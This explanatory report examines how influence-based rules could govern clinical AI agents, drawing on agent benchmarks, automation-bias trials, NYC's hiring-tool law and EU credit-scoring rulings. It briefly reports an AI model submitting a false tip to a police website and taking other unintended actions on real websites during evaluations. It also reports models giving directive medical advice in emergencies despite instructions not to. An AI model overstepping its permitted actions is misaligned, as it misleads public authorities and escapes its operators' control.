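Regulators could more easily divide responsibility if each failure had an obvious origin. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long administrative and clinical tasks, sorted 5,886 failed runs by cause. Poor clinical reasoning accounted for 35.4%, unfinished workflows for 23.3%, getting stuck or giving up for 15.6%, misread policies for 13.2% and misuse of tools for 10.7%. Crashes in the surrounding software that were unrelated to the agent's behaviour accounted for only 1.0%, but that figure depends on the researchers' decision to count timeouts and certain chains of tool errors against the agent.

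Some agent errors are fairly easy to recognise. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) calls it an "integration failure" when the last tool returns the right result but the agent gives the wrong answer. In the hospital, an agent making this error would receive a score of 8% and report that the patient could wait a year.

Other errors start well before anyone can see them. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), a test of agents outside medicine, researchers repaired the step they had identified as the main cause of each failure. This fixed 72.4% of the failures, so even with a complete log and time to experiment, they could not trace all of them correctly. A hospital investigating one mistaken scan would find it harder to trace the cause.

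Sometimes the problem lies in the connection between the agent and the tool. In *Error Analysis of Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning in LLMs on NeurIPS CURE-Bench Challenge*, Demirhan, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of their own agent, which answered questions about drug treatment. They found that 342,515 tool calls, over 99% of all failed calls, failed because a required input was missing. That is about 165 per question across 2,079 questions, which looks more like one repeated fault than many separate mistakes. The model left out the input, but a better interface might have caught the omission the first time, so the makers of the agent and the tool could each reasonably blame the other.

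### Telling a model not to direct the doctor

An agent can also change how directive the advice is. The maker of version B wants it to list options, because a specific instruction would fail the FDA's influence criteria. The easiest way to do this is to tell the language model not to give specific instructions.

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether that works. They told 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 that they were decision support tools without FDA authorisation, and that they must support a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. A longer version of the instruction added 48 examples copied from the FDA's guidance. The scenarios came from cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each one, the researchers asked first about preventive care, then about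 an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and finally wrote as a desperate intern who did not know what to do. They ran every scenario five times, so each figure below is based on 25 answers.

| Share of answers that were device-like | GPT-4, short instruction | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, short instruction | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
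| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The instruction worked when little was at stake but not when the patient was in danger. Adding the FDA's examples did not change the overall rate in emergencies, and Llama-3 became more directive towards the intern.

These models had no tools and received no images. Their answers were device-like because of what they told the doctor to do, which a test based on image analysis would not detect. The results also show that a system's influence can depend on the question. In one conversation, under the same instruction, a model could meet the criteria when asked about prevention and violate them when asked about an emergency.

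Breaking the criteria was not always bad for the patient, since a model that complied perfectly would have withheld a specific instruction during a cardiac arrest. The researchers judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but that is hard to reconcile with their table, which lists aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose.

The answers also did not make GPT-4 a medical device, because that depends on what its maker intends. The preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), called such answers "noncompliant", while the published version uses the more careful term "device-like". The study covered only two models, both now old, and newer models may follow such instructions better. But a maker who offers an instruction to the model as proof of intended use should expect the FDA to ask whether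 the instruction works. Code that lets the agent display only a list of options would be stronger evidence.

### Agents that change records

Version D does more than give advice, and the research system most like it performs well. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, built MIRA, an agent that orders tests, prescribes drugs and schedules operations in a simulated hospital record system. On 311 emergency cases reconstructed from real patients' records, it reached the correct diagnosis in 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians working under the same conditions. In a larger set of cases, it correctly diagnosed 98.6% of patients with appendicitis but 72.4% of those with pneumonia. Much of MIRA's work is deciding which test to order next, so orchestration can produce good results as well as errors, and a regulator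 who looked only at the tools would miss both.

In MIRA's simulation, the record system mostly carried out the agent's requests. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, instead made the tools in a simulated record system return outdated results, data about the wrong patient or no reply. Across nine set-ups of small open models, the agents failed between 32.2% and 67.8% of these trials, counting only tasks the same agent had solved when the tools worked.

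One of the faults shows why the tool is only partly to blame. The agent places an order and the system saves it, but the confirmation never arrives. If the agent tries again, the patient may get two scans, but if it wrongly assumes that the order went through, the patient gets none. In 60 trials where the system had saved the order, one model created 5 duplicates when left to itself, 51 when it followed a simple rule to retry, and none when an extra layer of software, MedGuard, checked the record before trying again.

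MedGuard raised the success rate for all nine set-ups, by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. Written advice on how to recover from faults helped one model somewhat and another not at all. But with MedGuard, Phi-4-mini left the record in an unsafe state in 71 of 202 trials that called for a change, up from 22 without it. A safeguard can therefore make an agent both more successful and more dangerous, so somebody has to test the two together. If the hospital installs the safeguard itself, neither the agent's maker nor the tools' makers will have tested that combination.

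In some incidents outside medicine, the computation was trivial and the action was what mattered. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The tip was labelled as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other unintended actions on real websites. The company called their impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A rule about software that submits reports to public authorities would have covered the tip, but a rule that applied only to specialised analysis would not, because filling in a web form requires none.

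### From test results to harm in hospitals

None of these figures measures the rate of harm in ordinary care. Zhan and colleagues caused the faults deliberately and state that their count of unsafe records is not an injury rate. Their results show what an agent does after a lost confirmation, but not how often hospital systems lose one. Incident reports describe real events, but they don't include the number of times agents did similar work safely or the number of errors that nobody noticed.

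The true rate of harm could be higher or lower than the test results suggest. Several of the tests used small or outdated models and deliberately hard questions, and a hospital doctor might catch the error. But hospital records are messier than most test data.

Clinical studies could narrow this range, but there are very few. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found 20 peer-reviewed studies of agents in clinical medicine. None was a prospective trial at several hospitals, and 65% used synthetic or specially selected data. The paper also cites a review with a stricter definition, which found seven studies. Only one of these involved an agent in use with real patients.

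It is also hard to tell how much benefit comes from orchestration itself. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic systems in computational pathology* that studies compare agents with systems that use different models, training data and amounts of computing. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) found only modest improvements from agent designs, which processed more than ten times as much text and took over twice as long.

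*Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) concludes that the evidence supports limited decision support under human oversight but does not yet justify autonomous clinical action. That would favour versions A to C over version D for now. To measure harm, a study would have to count how often the hospital used the agent, how often the agent was wrong, and how patients fared compared with usual care. For versions A to C, it would also have to record what doctors did with the agent's output, since an error that a doctor notices in time may not harm anyone.

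## Experiments on how far advice moves clinicians

An influence test works only if influence can be measured. When software leaves the decision to doctors, researchers have to compare the decisions doctors make with and without its output.

### Two measures of influence

The simpler measure is the share of decisions that change. Researchers can find this by having doctors decide before and after seeing the advice, or by comparing doctors who saw the advice with doctors who didn't.

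The other measure, weight of advice, suits numerical estimates such as a risk of cancer. It comes from experiments, described in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, in which people estimate a quantity, see an adviser's estimate and may then revise their own. The formula is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 20%, the software estimates 60%, and the doctor settles on 50%. The weight given to the advice is (50 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 0.75. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of advice-taking in schizophrenia, explains that a weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it completely, and 0.5 means they gave both opinions equal weight. The formula is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the denominator is zero.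 The result is also hard to interpret when someone moves away from the advice.

The two measures can give different results. Under the screening protocol described earlier, any risk of 6% or more leads to a repeat CT in three months. The doctor who moved from 20% to 50% would have ordered that scan anyway, so the advice didn't change the decision even though its weight was 0.75. If another doctor starts at 5%, sees advice of 9% and settles on 7%, the weight is only 0.5, but the patient gets a scan in three months instead of waiting a year or more.

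Both measures need to allow for what doctors would have done anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant much like an orchestrating agent. It listened to consultations and passed the conversation to one program that searched guidelines and another that proposed diagnoses. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients, and the assistant displayed its suggestions in 140 of them, chosen at random. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 57% of cases if they had seen it and 40% if they had not. The difference is about 17 points, so an auditor who counted all agreement as influence would have overestimated the assistant's influence more than threefold. The study was small enough that even this difference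 could be due to chance.

### When the advice is wrong

Wrong advice is useful for studying automation bias because a doctor who follows good advice may simply agree with it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions and viewed chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each participant worked on two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the participants also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

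Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The explanations recovered only 2.3 of the lost points. That difference could easily be chance, but the confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial that tested whether training protects doctors against language models' errors. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had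 planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model. The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, so doctors can defer to software even without the time pressure that the FDA associates with automation bias. However, the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the benefit of error-free advice.

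Both trials used written cases, so no patient could be harmed and no colleague could step in. There is also some evidence from ordinary care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultations, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the misreading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

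### Does reviewing the basis prevent over-reliance?

The FDA's fourth criterion is based on the assumption that professionals who can review the basis of a recommendation will not rely primarily on that recommendation. "Primarily" is not defined numerically in the statute, but a weight of advice above 0.5 would be a natural reading, because the software's estimate then counts for more than the doctor's own.

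On that reading, the average clinician is usually within the limit. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) gave British general practitioners (GPs) descriptions of hypothetical patients and the output of a real cancer risk calculator. On average, the GPs weighted the calculator and their own judgement equally. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, clinicians gave an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.44 and another clinician's advice 0.31. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, physicians deciding whom to admit to intensive care gave a computer model a weight of 0.34, although their median trust in such models was 4 out of 10. Doctors' stated trust in software is therefore a poor measure of how much it influences them.

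The weights varied widely around these averages. In the trial on imminent death, the standard deviation for the algorithm was 0.36, so some weights must have been well above 0.5. The averages don't show whether reviewing the basis for the advice made any difference.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues came closer to testing that in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). They built an agent, CORA, that searches guidelines and textbooks until it determines it has found enough, then gives an answer with the passages it relied on. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 dermatology questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer, rated whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Every physician therefore had to review the basis of the advice, whereas the criterion only requires that software make such a review possible.

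Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing CORA's output and abandoned 23 right ones. Their response depended heavily on whether they thought the passages supported the answer:

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
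| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The right-hand column supports the FDA's premise, since physicians who looked at the evidence and found it lacking almost always resisted a wrong answer. But most physicians gave up a correct answer when a passage seemed to support the wrong one, which counts against the premise (left-hand column). A passage can be about the right disease and drug without proving the claim, and physicians often failed to notice this.

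However, the second row covers only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not randomly assign good and bad passages, so physicians whom CORA had already partly persuaded may have been more likely to rate its sources as supportive. More time might also have helped the physicians, since the study was designed to take 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, which leaves less than two minutes for each question and its sources.

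Other studies have tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helps clinicians review its advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI, a bare answer from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the bare answer.

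That is the strongest result in favour of the premise, but the reasoning made radiologists more willing to follow correct answers without clearly making them better at rejecting wrong ones. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a bare answer. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning (80% against 75%). When the researchers looked only at cases in which GPT-4's output was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of showing the reasoning was no longer significant.

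In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians saw a model's answer first and its reasoning afterwards, and seeing the reasoning did not undo the effect of a misleading answer. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

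So the premise seems to hold when the doctor can see a flaw in the basis, and to fail when the basis looks sound. The log of the hospital agent's calls would probably help a doctor notice that the agent entered the wrong age into the risk calculator, but it would help much less if the agent chose a respectable calculator that performs badly on patients like this one. Checking several tools is also more work than checking one, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify.

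Software that provides an explanation can meet the criterion even if most doctors never read the explanation, because the criterion depends on the maker's intent.

### Lists and single answers

Two trials give reason to doubt that a list of options leaves a doctor freer than a single recommendation does. The FDA's third criterion suggests that it does, because under it the agency accepts lists more readily. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, the radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses were the most likely to follow GPT-4 when its first choice was wrong, giving that same diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. Part of the difference between formats may come from the cases themselves, because GPT-4 did not make errors on the same cases in each format. Its first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it wrote a list, and its answer was wrong in five when it gave a diagnosis alone.

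Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They gave 228 US critical care physicians descriptions of difficult sepsis patients and asked them to choose fluids and drugs for the next four hours. The software showed each physician either one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician got no advice on one randomly chosen case. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible choice.

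The single recommendation raised the share of physicians choosing the treatment it named from 8.0% to 26.8%. The list of options to consider raised the share choosing one of the listed treatments from 15.6% to 38.5%. By this measure, the list influenced physicians at least as much as the single recommendation, which is a problem for a rule that treats version B as support and version C as direction.

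The quality of the decisions is more surprising:

| What the physician saw | Best-rated treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from no advice, but giving a single recommendation did significantly better than listing options to avoid. Many physicians who received a poor recommendation chose a treatment close to it, for example by keeping the suggested amount of fluid but changing the drugs, and their choice was often better than the advice. A measure that records only whether physicians followed the advice would miss this influence.

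The researchers chose complex cases, most of the physicians worked at academic centres, and expert ratings don't measure survival. But the trial shows that a more direct format need not make doctors less thoughtful. A few participants wrote that a recommendation they disagreed with had made them think harder about the patient.

### Influence that helps, and advice that nobody follows

Following good advice is also influence. In CORA's trial, 133 answers switched between right and wrong, and 110 of them improved. A test that counted changed answers would correctly rate CORA as highly influential, but it could not distinguish CORA from a system that made 110 right answers wrong and corrected 23. In Cusacovich and colleagues' trial, the assistant that may have led doctors into errors also raised the share of consultations in which they listed the correct diagnosis among their top three, from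 62.3% to 74.6% after adjustment.

Too little influence can also be a problem. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few large trials with real patients. It involved 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) worked with or without a language model checking their notes. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious type of alert and judged 92% of its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts judged 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified.

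Treatment failed within two weeks for about 2% of patients in both groups. After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Greater influence might have produced a clearer benefit, although failures were so rare that the trial could easily have missed a modest one.

Access to a capable model does not guarantee influence either. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians a language model as well as their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% for these physicians and 74% for those without the model, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A regulator could not have predicted the effect on doctors from the model's score.

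The design of an AI system can change how doctors use its advice. In a trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had the clinician and the AI assess each case independently before the AI wrote a synthesis of the two opinions. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* provides the most direct evidence that making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice reduces over-reliance, but its participants were trainee teachers, so the result may not carry over to medicine. *From model failure to system harm* describes another approach, which is to withhold some of the model's recommendations.

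If judging first does protect doctors, weight-of-advice studies may reduce the influence they measure, because researchers must ask doctors for an estimate before showing them the advice. Version C might look harmless in such a study but have much more influence in a hospital where doctors see its suggestion before forming a view.

### The same software in different hospitals

Experience makes a large difference to how far wrong advice moves clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers gave only correct suggestions for the first ten images to make the system seem reliable,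 so these drops are probably larger than they would be for a tool with a mixed record.

Profession and task may matter too. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI when classifying images.

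The difficulty of the cases can reverse the effect. Cusacovich and colleagues' assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 in the easiest. The evidence on workload is weaker. The assistant seemed to help less when doctors had recently handled many cases, but this could have been chance, and the study did not establish whether busy doctors follow wrong advice more often.

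The same tool can also move doctors in opposite directions. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a study at five centres in which a tool built into the medical record reduced CT use by 6–10% among doctors who ordered many scans and slightly increased it among those who ordered few. The tool could therefore change many individual decisions without changing a hospital's overall CT count.

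These differences mean that a rule based on influence could cover a product in one hospital but not in another, even if the code is identical. Suppose, for illustration, that version C changes 40% of junior doctors' decisions and 10% of specialists', and that the rule covers software that changes more than 25% of decisions overall. In a hospital where juniors make 80% of the decisions, the agent would change 34% of them (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%), so the rule would apply. In one where juniors make 20%, it would change 16%, and the rule would not apply. A regulator could avoid this by testing every product on a standard panel of doctors, but the panel might not resemble the doctors at either hospital.

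### Small effects on many decisions

Software can influence medical decisions even if the doctor never sees it. In *Directional AI Advice*, an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot usually attached warnings to mentions of medication but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, but among all those offered access, the share leaving with a prescription fell 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share receiving a test rose 2.7 points from 23%. The changes occurred mainly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input.

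For every 1,000 patients offered the chatbot, about 46 fewer had a prescription and 27 more had a test. The effect shows up only in a comparison of the groups, so nobody could have identified which patients' care had changed. The researchers could not say whether the changes were good for patients overall.

Small shifts like these can change more decisions in total than large ones. Suppose one system changes 1% of 200,000 decisions a year and another changes 40% of 500. The first changes 2,000 decisions and the second changes 200. An oversight threshold of 10% of decisions changed would cover only the second system, while a threshold of 1,000 changed decisions a year would cover only the first.

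Whether a threshold should catch the first system or the second depends on how the changed decisions affect patients. If 2% of the first system's changes harm a patient and 50% of the second's do, the first harms 40 patients and the second harms 100. If 10% of the first system's changes were harmful, it would harm 200. Neither the share nor the number of changed decisions measures harm well, but the number at least increases as more hospitals adopt the system.

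The larger total is also much harder to detect. Researchers would need about 39,000 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual significance level, that a system had raised the share of patients for whom doctors make a given decision from 50% to 51%. They would need only about 20 to detect a rise from 30% to 70%. A maker could therefore measure the second system's influence in an afternoon with a few dozen doctors, but could hardly measure the first's before selling it.

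A threshold based on the number of decisions has another disadvantage for makers, because sales would determine whether the rule covers their software. Version C might be exempt in its first ten hospitals and covered in the eleventh, with no change to the agent or to how doctors use it. A threshold based on the share would be more stable for makers, but it would exempt a system like the first one no matter how many hospitals used it. A rule could cover software that crosses either threshold, if someone kept counting after the sale.

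## How laws that turn on influence have worked in practice

The thresholds in those examples are invented, but lawmakers and courts have set real ones, mostly for hiring and lending. In both fields, software scores a person and somebody else decides how to use the score, as a doctor does with version C's suggestion. New York City's law on hiring tools has the fullest public record.

### How New York defined "substantially assist"

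Employers in New York City may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) defines these tools by both their method and their influence. The tool must be a process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and it must produce a simplified output, such as a score, that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

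The council did not define "substantially assist". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, did so in its final rule, which recognises only three cases. The employer must do one of the following:

- rely solely on the tool's output
- give the output more weight than any other criterion
- use the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

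Under the rule, whether the law covers a hiring score depends on how the score's weight ranks among the criteria, not on its share of the decision. A score that counts for 45% of the decision falls outside the law if an interview counts for the other 55%, even though in ordinary English that score substantially assists the decision. A score that counts for only 20% falls within the law if eight other criteria count for 10% each.

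An employer could take advantage of this by buying two scores and weighting each at 30% and the interview at 40%. If the city treats the scores as separate criteria, neither outweighs the interview, and the employer needs no audit for software that accounts for 60% of the decision. An orchestrating agent that merged the two scores into one recommendation would bring the employer back under the law, because the recommendation would outweigh the interview.

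The rule is broader about when in the hiring process a tool is used. In one of the agency's examples, an employer that uses a tool only to screen CVs and schedule interviews still needs an audit, even though people make the final hiring decision. This matters for agents, which often influence decisions early by determining what a person gets to consider.

### What 391 employers published

About five months after enforcement began in July 2023, 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers for the required documents. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that the students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

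The roughly 95% of employers for which the study found no published audit were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It might not know about the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be keeping its audit private to limit its legal risk. The students may also have missed a document on an obscure page, or a notice that the employer sent by post or email. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can confirm that an employer complied but not that it failed to. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes employers becoming more cautious about the software, so some may have stopped using it in response to the law.

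The true compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. 18 audits would mean a compliance rate of 46% if 10% of the employers used one, and 8% if 60% did.

Counts of published audits have the same limitation, since they do not show what share of covered employers published one. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found results from five companies in the first months of enforcement, and researchers had found 116 audits by November 2024. The searches differed, but more employers were clearly publishing.

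The main difficulty is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. *Null Compliance* points out that two employers could use identical models and have different obligations because one says it gives the score more weight. The law has no formal procedure for challenging that choice. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls employers' discretion "unfettered".

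This discretion also makes the published results hard to interpret. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which divides each group's success rate by that of the most successful group. In one of the city's examples, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.82. US employers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the audits Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private or decided that the law did not apply. The study therefore cannot show whether the law has reduced discrimination.

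### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the first two years of enforcement by DCWP, the city agency responsible for the AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

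The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. In June 2025 it told the city council that it had not received many and was taking an "education-first approach". But 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. A rejected candidate is also unlikely to know that a tool scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score.

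The 17 potential problems were not proven breaches, and they concerned companies that had published something. The Comptroller's comparison provides little evidence about employers that decided the law did not apply to them, and an influence test is hardest to enforce against those employers.

DCWP accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. The interviews and demonstrations are the most useful of these changes for an influence test, because an official who watches a recruiter review candidates can see whether the recruiter considers anything besides the score.

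The agency now has a larger budget and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. A November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the city's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. According to Hoodline (2026), a council member has proposed an AI office within DCWP to handle complaints. All this makes stricter enforcement more likely. Better evidence would be cases in which the agency disputes an employer's claim that its tool has too little influence to be covered.

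### SCHUFA and the firm that only computes a score

New York's law places duties on employers, although most of them rent their tools from other companies. The EU's highest court had to decide whether an influence test could apply to the company that supplies the score.

A lender refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that it was clear that the computation was automatic and that the article covers decisions to grant credit. The difficult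 question was whether a score is itself a decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract. The credit agency SCHUFA could therefore be making automated decisions even though it never granted or refused a loan.

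The Court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions. The lender usually could not explain it either, because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. A lender whose staff signed each refusal might also argue that its own decision was not solely automated. The applicant would then have no one to ask for an explanation. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's warning of a "lacuna in legal protection" if scoring were treated as merely preparatory.

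Splitting a medical product into an agent and its tools can open a similar gap. Lölfing and Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, read the ruling as covering acts that prepare a decision, which fits version C well. Under the Court's reasoning, a doctor's signature on the order for the repeat CT would not be enough to make the agent's suggestion merely preparatory. If the doctors almost always signed, the suggestion could itself be the decision.

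The ruling is harder to apply to the hospital's chain of programs than to SCHUFA's single score. Under the screening protocol, the calculator's 8% practically determines the next step, so the calculator resembles SCHUFA. But the agent chose the calculator and entered the values, so it could also count as the decision-maker. Article 22 binds whoever controls the processing of personal data. If the hospital runs the agent on its own patients' data, the controller is probably the hospital, not the agent's maker.

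The Court accepted the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and did not itself measure how much lenders relied on the score. Nor did it specify how much less they could rely on a score and still count as drawing strongly on it. A score's legal status can therefore depend on how lenders use it, which the credit agency may not know. Michalsons notes that the Court returned the case to Germany to decide whether a national exemption applied.

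A later ruling, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, February 2025), clarified what people can demand once Article 22 applies, but did not define "strongly". A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, an authority or court must weigh the competing interests. For an agent, the explanation would presumably have to include why it chose one calculator over another.

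### California and Colorado

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) began with a very broad influence test and narrowed it twice. National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November* describes the first change. In 2023 the agency proposed to cover systems that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part". A year later it proposed to cover systems that replaced human decision-making or were a "key factor" in it.

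The final version covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

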